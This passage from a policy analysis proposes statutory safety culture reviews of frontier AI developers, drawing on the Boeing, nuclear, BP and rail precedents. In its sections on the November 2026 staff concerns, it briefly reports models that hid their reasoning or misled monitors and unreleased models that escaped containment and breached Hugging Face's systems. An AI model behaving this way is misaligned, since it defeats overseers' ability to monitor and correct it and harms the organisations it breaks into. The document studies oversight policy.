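A scientific panel of independent experts can start this process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. The Commission may then investigate, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information for it. Its alerts concern models, so an expert who learned that a developer was punishing engineers for raising concerns would have to connect this to a risk from a particular model.

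The Commission's power to evaluate is also about the model. Testers can look for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, but these tests would not reveal whether a company's engineers had wanted to delay the release. The Act's rules on general-purpose models also don't expressly allow the Commission to interview employees. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it can inspect premises and interview people who consent. If the same company makes both a model and the product built on it, the AI Office has the powers of a product safety authority, including the power to inspect premises, but it can use them only to check whether the product complies.

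The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the organization. Developers can sign it to show how they meet the Act's requirements. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to assign clear responsibility for systemic risks and to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists possible signs of one, and several could have come from the Boeing panel's report:

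- Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- The people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
- The company does not retaliate against workers who take information about systemic risks to the authorities.

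The item on anonymous surveys is more specific than anything in section 103. If a signatory had run such a survey, the Commission could plausibly demand the results as information needed to assess compliance. This is probably the most direct way any of these regulators could get evidence about a developer's culture under an AI law now in force.

But the items are examples, and a signatory does not have to run a survey. A company that ran one would write the questions and choose whom to ask. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A developer that hasn't signed must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, but it can show that it complies in other ways. The Commission would also struggle to justify recalling a model because of a bad survey alone. It would need to show that the weak culture had led the developer to break one of its duties, or that the model posed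 a serious risk.

### Federal law already in force

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety requirements for frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 established reviews of advanced AI for cybersecurity risks, but developers take part voluntarily (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that companies decide how much voluntary transparency reveals, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories. The coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits of AI models, which would still leave a company's culture largely unexamined.

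An older law allows broader questions about how a company is run. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to answer written questions about their organization, conduct, practices and management, even if it does not suspect a violation. In September 2025, it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions.

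The FTC could therefore ask a developer how it handles internal safety complaints, how many it received last year and how many led to a change. The company would supply the answers itself, though, and its lawyers would almost certainly review them first. A 6(b) study can produce a public report, but developers don't need the FTC's authorization to build AI models, so the FTC would have no authorization to suspend if the answers were bad.

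### Bills before Congress

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would set up two levels of outside scrutiny. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework had real power. Few auditors could judge that from documents alone, because it depends on how the organization works.

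The bill would add continuous assessment by an independent verification organization for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Department of Commerce would license and oversee these organizations. They would assess the company's "governance policies and practices" and its framework, and report at least every six months. The under secretary in charge could order an extra assessment at any time to monitor a significant change in risk, including after a critical safety incident or a major change to the company's operations.

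The assessors would have stronger rights of access than the Boeing panel. They could ask for unredacted records, systems and personnel without first winning a vote, and a developer that refused would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. Their reports would go to the government and the company at the same time, and the company would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days.

The bill does not explicitly require the assessors to examine safety culture. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An assessor could reasonably argue that a company cannot monitor such risks if its engineers are afraid to report them. Another could take "governance" to mean committees and written policies,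 which the bill would also permit.

The developer would also choose and pay its assessor. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would require assessors to be independent of the AI industry and allow the government to revoke their licenses. But very few companies would meet the $5 billion threshold, so losing one client could seriously hurt an assessor's business.

The strongest sanction in the bill is an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can issue one only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. Even a serious finding that employees feared retaliation would not normally meet that test.

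Other proposals are less developed:

- In an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan combined transparency, whistleblower protection and independent verification with a three-year limit on state regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).
- Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
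- Three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. It includes safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers, and would let states adopt stronger rules. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill's text as forthcoming.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason magazine described it in November 2026. Such a department might be a natural home for culture reviews, but the bill is mainly about which systems companies may build.

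None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again. If a later Congress adopts a version that overrides state law, it could eliminate the state routes to a review without replacing them.

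### What Congress could do without a licensing system

Congress could pass a short statute ordering a single review of frontier AI developers, as section 103 did for Boeing, without first passing a general AI law. The FAA's certification system gave the Boeing review leverage, but Congress has investigated private companies without such a system. In 2009 it created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, with subpoena power, to examine the causes of the crisis, including corporate governance and executive pay. The commission subpoenaed Goldman Sachs in 2010 after complaining about how the bank had answered its requests.

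A statute of this kind could avoid singling out one company by covering every developer above a computing threshold. It would need to include powers to compel evidence and penalize refusal, because AI developers have no equivalent of an ODA that the government could threaten to withdraw. Companies could normally contest a demand for evidence before a judge. A public report from the review could be useful even if no agency had the power to act on it.

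Congressional committees can already do part of this work. They can subpoena documents and sworn testimony if the inquiry serves a legislative purpose, and deciding whether to regulate AI companies clearly qualifies. A committee could ask a developer for its staff surveys, internal safety complaints and the minutes of meetings where executives decided to release a model. House investigators learned a great deal about the 737 MAX this way.

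A committee is a poor substitute for a panel in other ways. The majority party largely controls its subpoenas and its report, so the minority can more easily dismiss the findings as partisan. Few committees employ people who know how to assess an organization's culture. If a witness or company refuses to cooperate, the committee can seek a contempt prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring one. The committee can also file a civil suit, but that can take years. A committee also cannot use its findings to fine a developer or block a model's release.

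### The missing powers

The table shows the nearest thing to a culture review under each law.

| Law | Who could act | What would permit it | Records and interviews | What the authority could withhold or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General | A suspected violation | Yes, under general state law | Nothing; fines only |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney General or the new office | A suspected violation | Yes, under the Attorney General's general powers | Nothing; fines only |
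| EU AI Act | European Commission | Doubts about compliance, or a suspected systemic risk | Records, but no express power to interview | Access to the EU market, for the model |
| FTC Act, section 6(b) | FTC | The FTC's own decision | Written answers and records | Nothing |
| Congressional subpoenas | A committee | A legislative purpose | Yes | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | Department of Commerce, through a licensed assessor | A regular schedule, or the under secretary's order | Yes | Use of the model, if catastrophe is imminent |

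The AI laws in force lack four things that a culture review would need. No authority can order a review of a developer's organization, as opposed to its models or its compliance. No event inside a company, such as retaliation or the loss of its safety staff, is enough to start one. Outside experts have no right to interview employees in private about how the company treats safety. And no authority can make a developer's permission to train or release a model depend on the review's findings.

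Congress gave the Boeing panel versions of the first and third powers, and the FAA already had the fourth. The second was unnecessary, because Congress ordered the review itself.

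## How a culture review of an AI developer could be triggered and designed

Nobody appears to have proposed a law that would send an expert panel into an AI company to review its safety culture. Several authors have asked for parts of such a review, mostly through private auditors or an independent accident investigator. The design below is therefore original analysis, which adapts section 103 and borrows from culture reviews in the nuclear, chemical and railroad industries.

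### Proposals that come close

The nearest proposal to such a review is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws on the 737 MAX and the 2020 Act and calls for auditors from private firms and nonprofits to examine a developer's safety culture. The paper argues that this would end the reliance on companies "grading their own homework" without assuming that governments have the skill and speed to do all the work themselves. But private auditors need clients, so unless a law prevented it, a developer whose engineers were afraid to raise concerns could refuse the audit or hire a firm known for lenient reports.

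*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with the organizations behind the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX. Normalization of deviance, a term from a study of Challenger, means that people depart from a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the departure slowly becomes normal practice. The paper attributes this to production pressure, past luck mistaken for proof of safety, internal divisions that keep bad news from decision-makers, and regulators who grow too close to companies. It argues that all four are present in AI development and concludes that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure. If so, an audit that checks whether a developer followed its own framework would miss the problem, which is a strong argument for reviewing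 culture as well.

They recommend safety teams that can halt a release without being overruled by the managers under pressure to ship, and written answers to formal safety objections. They also want an AI counterpart to the NTSB, and outside evaluators whose access does not depend on the developer's cooperation and whose funding does not come from the developer. They do not call for a culture review ordered by statute.

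They acknowledge that their evidence has limits. They chose well-documented disasters, so the cases cannot show how often such organizations fail. Departures of safety researchers and repeated rewriting of safety policies could also occur at a company that is learning rather than drifting. They suggest checking whether a company revises its policies after new safety information, which would point to learning, or after its competitors' moves, which would point to drift. Outsiders can try this with published policies, but a panel with access to drafts and minutes could do it much better.

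*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a safety culture is "not an instrument to be deployed". Such a culture makes certain actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but does not perform them. A panel reviewing an AI developer can find out whether engineers feel able to object to a release, but it cannot create that confidence by recommending a training course.

Outsiders today mostly assess companies' published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' published frameworks, and eight got 10 percent or less for risk culture. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 percent, with Anthropic getting credit for mandatory security training and xAI for possibly surveying its staff. A company could raise such a score by adding a paragraph to its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more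 companies were having outsiders evaluate their models' risks, but that these reviews were "far from independent".

### Four ways to start a review

| Trigger | What starts it | Who can stop or delay it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special law (Boeing) | Congress passes an act after a disaster | Either chamber, the president, or the agency told to convene the panel | 658 days from the second crash to the law, and 1,156 more to the report |
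| Standing rule (nuclear plants) | Inspection findings or performance data cross a threshold | The regulator's executive director, who must inform the commissioners | About two weeks from a final finding to the letter changing the plant's rating |
| Investigator's recommendation (BP) | Investigators suspect a cultural problem behind an accident | The company, by refusing | 147 days from the explosion to the recommendation, 68 more to the panel's formation, and about 15 months more to its report |
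| Regulator's own decision (Norfolk Southern) | The regulator decides a review is needed | The regulator's leaders | 40 days from the derailment to the start, then two months of assessment |

Of these, only the nuclear rule does not need a new decision each time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades inspection findings and performance indicators by color, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red for high. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) puts a plant in the fourth of five performance categories if it has one red or more than one yellow. The NRC then expects the operator to arrange a safety culture assessment by qualified people from outside the company. The agency also does its own assessment under inspection procedure 95003, unless it has validated the outsiders' methods and work and can rely on them. Skipping this step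 is a deviation from the rules and needs the executive director's approval. A plant in the fifth category has to shut down.

This is the rule as of May 2026, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed the entry criteria for three of the categories (*Change Notice 26-022*, 2026). The agency reissued procedure 95003 on October 23, according to its list of procedures. A standing rule is harder to ignore than a single instruction from Congress, but the agency can still change the thresholds itself.

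The thresholds are also high. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, for 2025, 90 of the 95 US reactors were in the top category and five were in the second. No plant's rating therefore called for a culture review. This may be because all the plants are well run or because the rule reacts too late. An internal review at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended allowing an independent culture evaluation in the second category where circumstances warranted it. The May 2026 changes partly address this with guidance on following up culture problems that inspectors notice at that level.

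A review system for AI developers should copy the nuclear regulator's low threshold for findings that employees did not feel free to raise concerns. The NRC needs 20 findings about human performance in a year's inspections before it treats them as a pattern, but only one finding of this kind in 18 months. The low threshold makes sense because one proven case suggests others that nobody dared to report.

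The BP case shows that an investigator can prompt a culture review without the power to order one. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at the company's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 170. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, issued an urgent recommendation before finishing its inquiry. Its *Urgent Recommendation* (2005) listed equipment failures and managers' decision to start the unit despite known faults. *CSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendation to BP Global Board* (2005) called on BP's directors to commission an independent panel on safety management and culture at all five of the company's North American refineries. It was the agency's first urgent recommendation, according to the timeline in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*.

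BP agreed, and chose former Secretary of State James Baker to chair an 11-member panel. Although BP formed and paid for the panel, in January 2007 the panel reported "material deficiencies" in safety at the five refineries and made ten recommendations, according to the Chemical Safety Board. But BP had strong reasons to agree to the review after 15 deaths. The FAA has not announced the second Boeing panel that the NTSB recommended.

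The Federal Railroad Administration moved fastest, assessing Norfolk Southern from March 15 to May 15, 2023, after one of the company's trains derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, on February 3. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the assessment would go beyond existing audits, look for risks that current regulations did not cover, guide enforcement and end in a public report. The agency later did a similar 60-day assessment of CSX, another large railroad, and published the *CSX Safety Culture Assessment Report* (2025).

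A discretionary review also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the agency choosing to act. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the agency had made earlier recommendations to Norfolk Southern and that the company had not responded to them comprehensively. The larger review came only after the derailment. A year after the accident, the agency's administrator was still urging the railroad's chief executive to keep "a relentless focus on safety" (Bose, 2024, *FRA Administrator Bose Letter to Mr. Alan Shaw*). A new administrator with other priorities might not have sent that letter.

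### The staff concerns of November 2026

A recent case can be used to test the four triggers before any disaster. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

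Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would choose profits over safety. This resembles the "disconnect" the panel found at Boeing. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to allow for more security.

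The Axios report does not establish that either company has a bad safety culture. Axios did not say how many employees shared the doubts, and it did not report that anyone was punished for objecting. It described open debate inside both companies, which a healthy organization should have when its experts disagree. But employees who trust their leaders to weigh a warning do not usually take it to a journalist. A culture review would be a good way to find out whether either company's safety culture is bad, and outsiders have no other reliable way.

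Would any of the triggers have started one?

A special law almost certainly would not trigger a review before a model's release. Congress passed section 103, which ordered the Boeing review, only after two fatal crashes, and an unreleased model has caused no deaths. In July 2026, unreleased models escaped containment during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), dated July 29, called on Congress to open an investigation immediately and examine whether AI developers needed independent oversight. Even if Congress had passed a law that week, an agency would still have had to convene the panel.

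Whether a standing rule would have triggered a review depends on what it measured. If it counted only harm or failed safety tests, the staff's doubts would not have counted. If it counted losses of control, the Hugging Face incident would have triggered a review at OpenAI four months before the Axios story, and the reviewers might have been asking about the next model while staff were still arguing over it. The rule would not have triggered a review at Anthropic on that ground.

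AI has no permanent investigator that could recommend a culture review. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the federal government created in 2022 and modeled on the NTSB. The board had no statutory basis or subpoena power, and a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation. An AI investigator created the same way might not last any longer, and it would normally wait for an accident before investigating.

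Only a regulator with discretion could have acted directly on the Axios report, perhaps within weeks. It could also have decided that anonymous complaints were not enough, much as the FAA turned down Senator Cantwell's early request for a special audit of Boeing.

The best arrangement is probably a standing rule with discretion on top. A law could oblige a regulator to start a review after any of these events:

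- a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception;
- an authority confirms one case of retaliation against someone who raised a safety concern;
- an anonymous staff survey, run by outsiders every year, falls below a set level on willingness to speak up;
- a set number of employees, perhaps 50, ask for a review in confidence.

The FRONTIER Act, the pending House bill, would require companies to report the events in the first item within 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The last item fits the November case best, because it would let worried employees show a regulator how many of them there are without going to the press. Employees with an unrelated grievance could misuse it, so the regulator should be able to close a petition after a short inquiry, as long as it publishes its reasons.

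### Section 103, adapted

Congress gave the Boeing panel an international aviation manual as its standard. AI has no equivalent, but much of what a culture review covers is not specific to aircraft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting an Independent NRC Safety Culture Assessment* defines safety culture as a shared commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals". An AI law could adopt that definition, add Reason's five components of safety culture and the signs of a healthy risk culture in the EU code of practice, and require the panel to judge the culture itself as well as the procedures meant to promote it.

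The panel should also have to trace actual decisions, which would give it firmer evidence than general impressions. It might take a developer's last five decisions to train, use or release a major model, and ask who objected, who heard the objection, how they responded and what happened afterward to the person who objected.

**The seats.** A panel of 24 people with other jobs is slow to assemble. Twelve could cover the necessary expertise.

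| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Specialists in safety culture and organizational psychology | 3 |
| AI safety researchers with no financial interest in any developer | 3 |
| Investigators or regulators from other hazardous industries | 2 |
| Former employees of frontier developers | 1 |
| A representative elected by the reviewed company's staff in a secret ballot | 1 |
| Computer security specialist | 1 |
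| Lawyer | 1 |

Section 103's seats for other companies in the industry would not work in a review of an AI developer. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall on roughly five companies. They are all rivals, so none should see another's internal messages. The regulator should not have a seat either, because its own oversight may be in question.

Congress was right to make findings easier to pass than recommendations. On a 12-member AI panel, a finding should need five votes, the same share the Boeing panel required, and a recommendation should need eight. No single group in the table could then block either one. Getting access to evidence should be easier than it was for the Boeing panel, which needed more votes to demand a document than to publish a finding. Any three members of an AI panel should be able to demand records or an interview,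 and a judge should be able to stop unreasonable requests.

The panel would need subpoena power, and it should be able to question contractors and former employees too. Barkett and colleagues name three former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who have publicly described safety concerns there. The right to interview employees in Section 103 would not have covered any of them. The law should override confidentiality agreements for anything said to the panel and protect people who speak to it.

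The panel should also order its own survey, which the Boeing panel did not do. A developer with a few thousand employees is small enough for an outside firm to ask everyone, and the panel could publish the questions, response rate and results. It should withhold results for very small teams, where a single answer might identify someone.

**Secrecy.** Panel members should sign confidentiality agreements with the government, not the company. They should have assistants who are cleared to see confidential material, which the Boeing panel had to work without. They should read sensitive records on the developer's premises or on secured computers.

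Section 103's rules on publication can stay almost as they are, except that the company would receive the report at the same time as the regulator and Congress. Technical details that could help someone steal or misuse a model would go into a confidential annex. The panel, not the company, would decide what belonged in the annex.

Unlike Boeing, an AI developer should have to respond to each recommendation itself, publicly and within 60 days, by either setting a completion date or giving its reasons for refusing. It would be fined if it missed a date it had set.

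A stronger sanction would bar the developer from putting a new model into use until it had answered any serious finding. The ban would have to cover use inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and some people want frontier models to stay inside the companies. But automatic suspension for any bad finding would be a mistake. Employees would know that an honest answer could halt their colleagues' work and lower the value of their own shares, and panel members might soften a finding to avoid a suspension.

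**Repeat reviews.** Unlike the Boeing panel, an AI panel should keep working after it publishes its report. It should repeat its survey after a year with the same questions, and check a sample of completed recommendations. A reasonable model is the NRC's practice, which allows it to monitor a plant more closely for up to two years after it closes the findings that caused the concern.

### The speed of the review and the speed of releases

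Suppose a law had ordered a review of Anthropic on March 14, 2023, the day it released its first Claude model, and the report had taken 1,156 days, as the Boeing report did. The dates of Anthropic's release announcements show what the panel would have missed.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 14, 2023 | First Claude released; law signed |
| 119 | July 11, 2023 | Claude 2 |
| 356 | March 4, 2024 | Claude 3 |
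| 464 | June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 713 | February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 794 | May 16, 2025 | Panel's first meeting |
| 800 | May 22, 2025 | Claude 4 |
| 986 | November 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 1,156 | May 13, 2026 | Panel's report |

The panel would have met for the first time six days before the release of Claude 4, and most of the decisions it was supposed to examine would have been made under procedures the company had since replaced. Its report could not have influenced any of those releases, but it might still have been useful, because a company's culture changes more slowly than its products.

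More than two-thirds of the 1,156 days passed before the Boeing panel met. A law could remove most of that delay by requiring the regulator to keep a list of vetted, cleared experts and the panel to convene 30 days after a trigger, even if the regulator did nothing. The railroad assessments suggest that two months of fieldwork is feasible, although a regulator's own staff did those. With three months for gathering evidence and one for writing, the report would arrive about five months after the trigger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six months after Claude 4, so even this schedule would only just keep pace with new models.

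### Objections

There is no agreed standard of AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that most of what a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI would need in order to work did not yet exist, including basics such as measurement methods and institutions to do the assessing. A culture review depends less on these than a safety test does, because a panel can establish that an executive never saw a warning, or saw it and didn't answer, without deciding whether the warning was correct. Their absence matters more when the panel assesses informed culture, which requires leaders to know the current hazards. If a company's own researchers disagree about whether a model can be controlled, the panel can only check that leaders have been told about the disagreement accurately.

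*The government has delegated no authority to AI developers, so it has none to withdraw.* The threat of withdrawal helped at Boeing, but BP and Norfolk Southern went through culture reviews that did not depend on delegated authority. BP was under intense public pressure, and Norfolk Southern faced a regulator that could inspect and penalize it. An AI developer facing neither public pressure nor such a regulator could ignore a panel without subpoena power, so the statute matters more for AI than it did for aviation.

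*Almost everyone who understands frontier AI models has worked for the companies that develop them.* Barkett and colleagues argue that people gain this expertise by building frontier systems, so it accumulates inside the developers. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that real enforcement is lacking if the only capable auditors work for the companies being regulated. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an awkward alternative because it tests models under voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

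A culture panel needs fewer technical experts than a model evaluation does. Tracy Dillinger, the psychologist on the Boeing panel, did not need to know how to design a flight control system. The AI researchers on a panel could come from universities, nonprofits and government, and the law should bar anyone who holds shares or options in a developer, whereas section 103 only required disclosure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund so that no assessor depends on one client. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, which a company could threaten to stop after a bad report.

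*AI developers have few unions.* At Boeing, unions supplied panel members, surveys and some protection for people who spoke. An elected representative and a survey of all staff would replace some of this, but no design would fully make up for the lack of an organization with its own lawyers and years of records. One elected employee might also feel exposed, though the law could reduce that risk by letting staff elect a former colleague.

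*Outsiders could leak or steal valuable secrets.* A model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, would be worth a great deal to a rival or a foreign government. A culture panel needs minutes, messages, safety reports and personnel records, not the weights or the training code. Some of these records will describe weaknesses in a model or in the company's security, so the panel should read them under supervision and keep no copies. The Boeing panel also worked with proprietary records. A developer could still use security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing records, so a judge should make the final decision about access.

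*The Constitution limits searches and compelled speech.* In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the employer refuses them entry. They can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest a demand for their guest records before a neutral decision-maker. An AI law could meet both requirements by publishing its triggers in advance and letting developers challenge a subpoena in court. The law would also need to set short deadlines for the judge, because a determined company could use up much of a five-month schedule with challenges.

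The free speech question is less settled. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. An AI developer might argue that a duty to describe its own culture, or to explain publicly why it rejected a recommendation, similarly forces it to speak on a controversial subject. The panel's report would be less open to this challenge because the government would be publishing its own conclusions. If a court struck down the duty to respond in public, the company could still respond to the regulator, which could publish a list of open and closed recommendations.

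*Employees will give rehearsed answers.* AI developers' lawyers would surely brief employees, as Boeing's did. The panel should draw names at random from the full staff list, interview people away from the office and never tell the company whom it has chosen. Those measures protect people who want to talk but do little about rehearsed answers, so the panel also has to rely on records made before anyone expected a review. It should trust those records over an interview if, for example, an engineer says that leaders always welcome objections but messages from the week of a release show that the engineer asked twice for a delay and got no reply.
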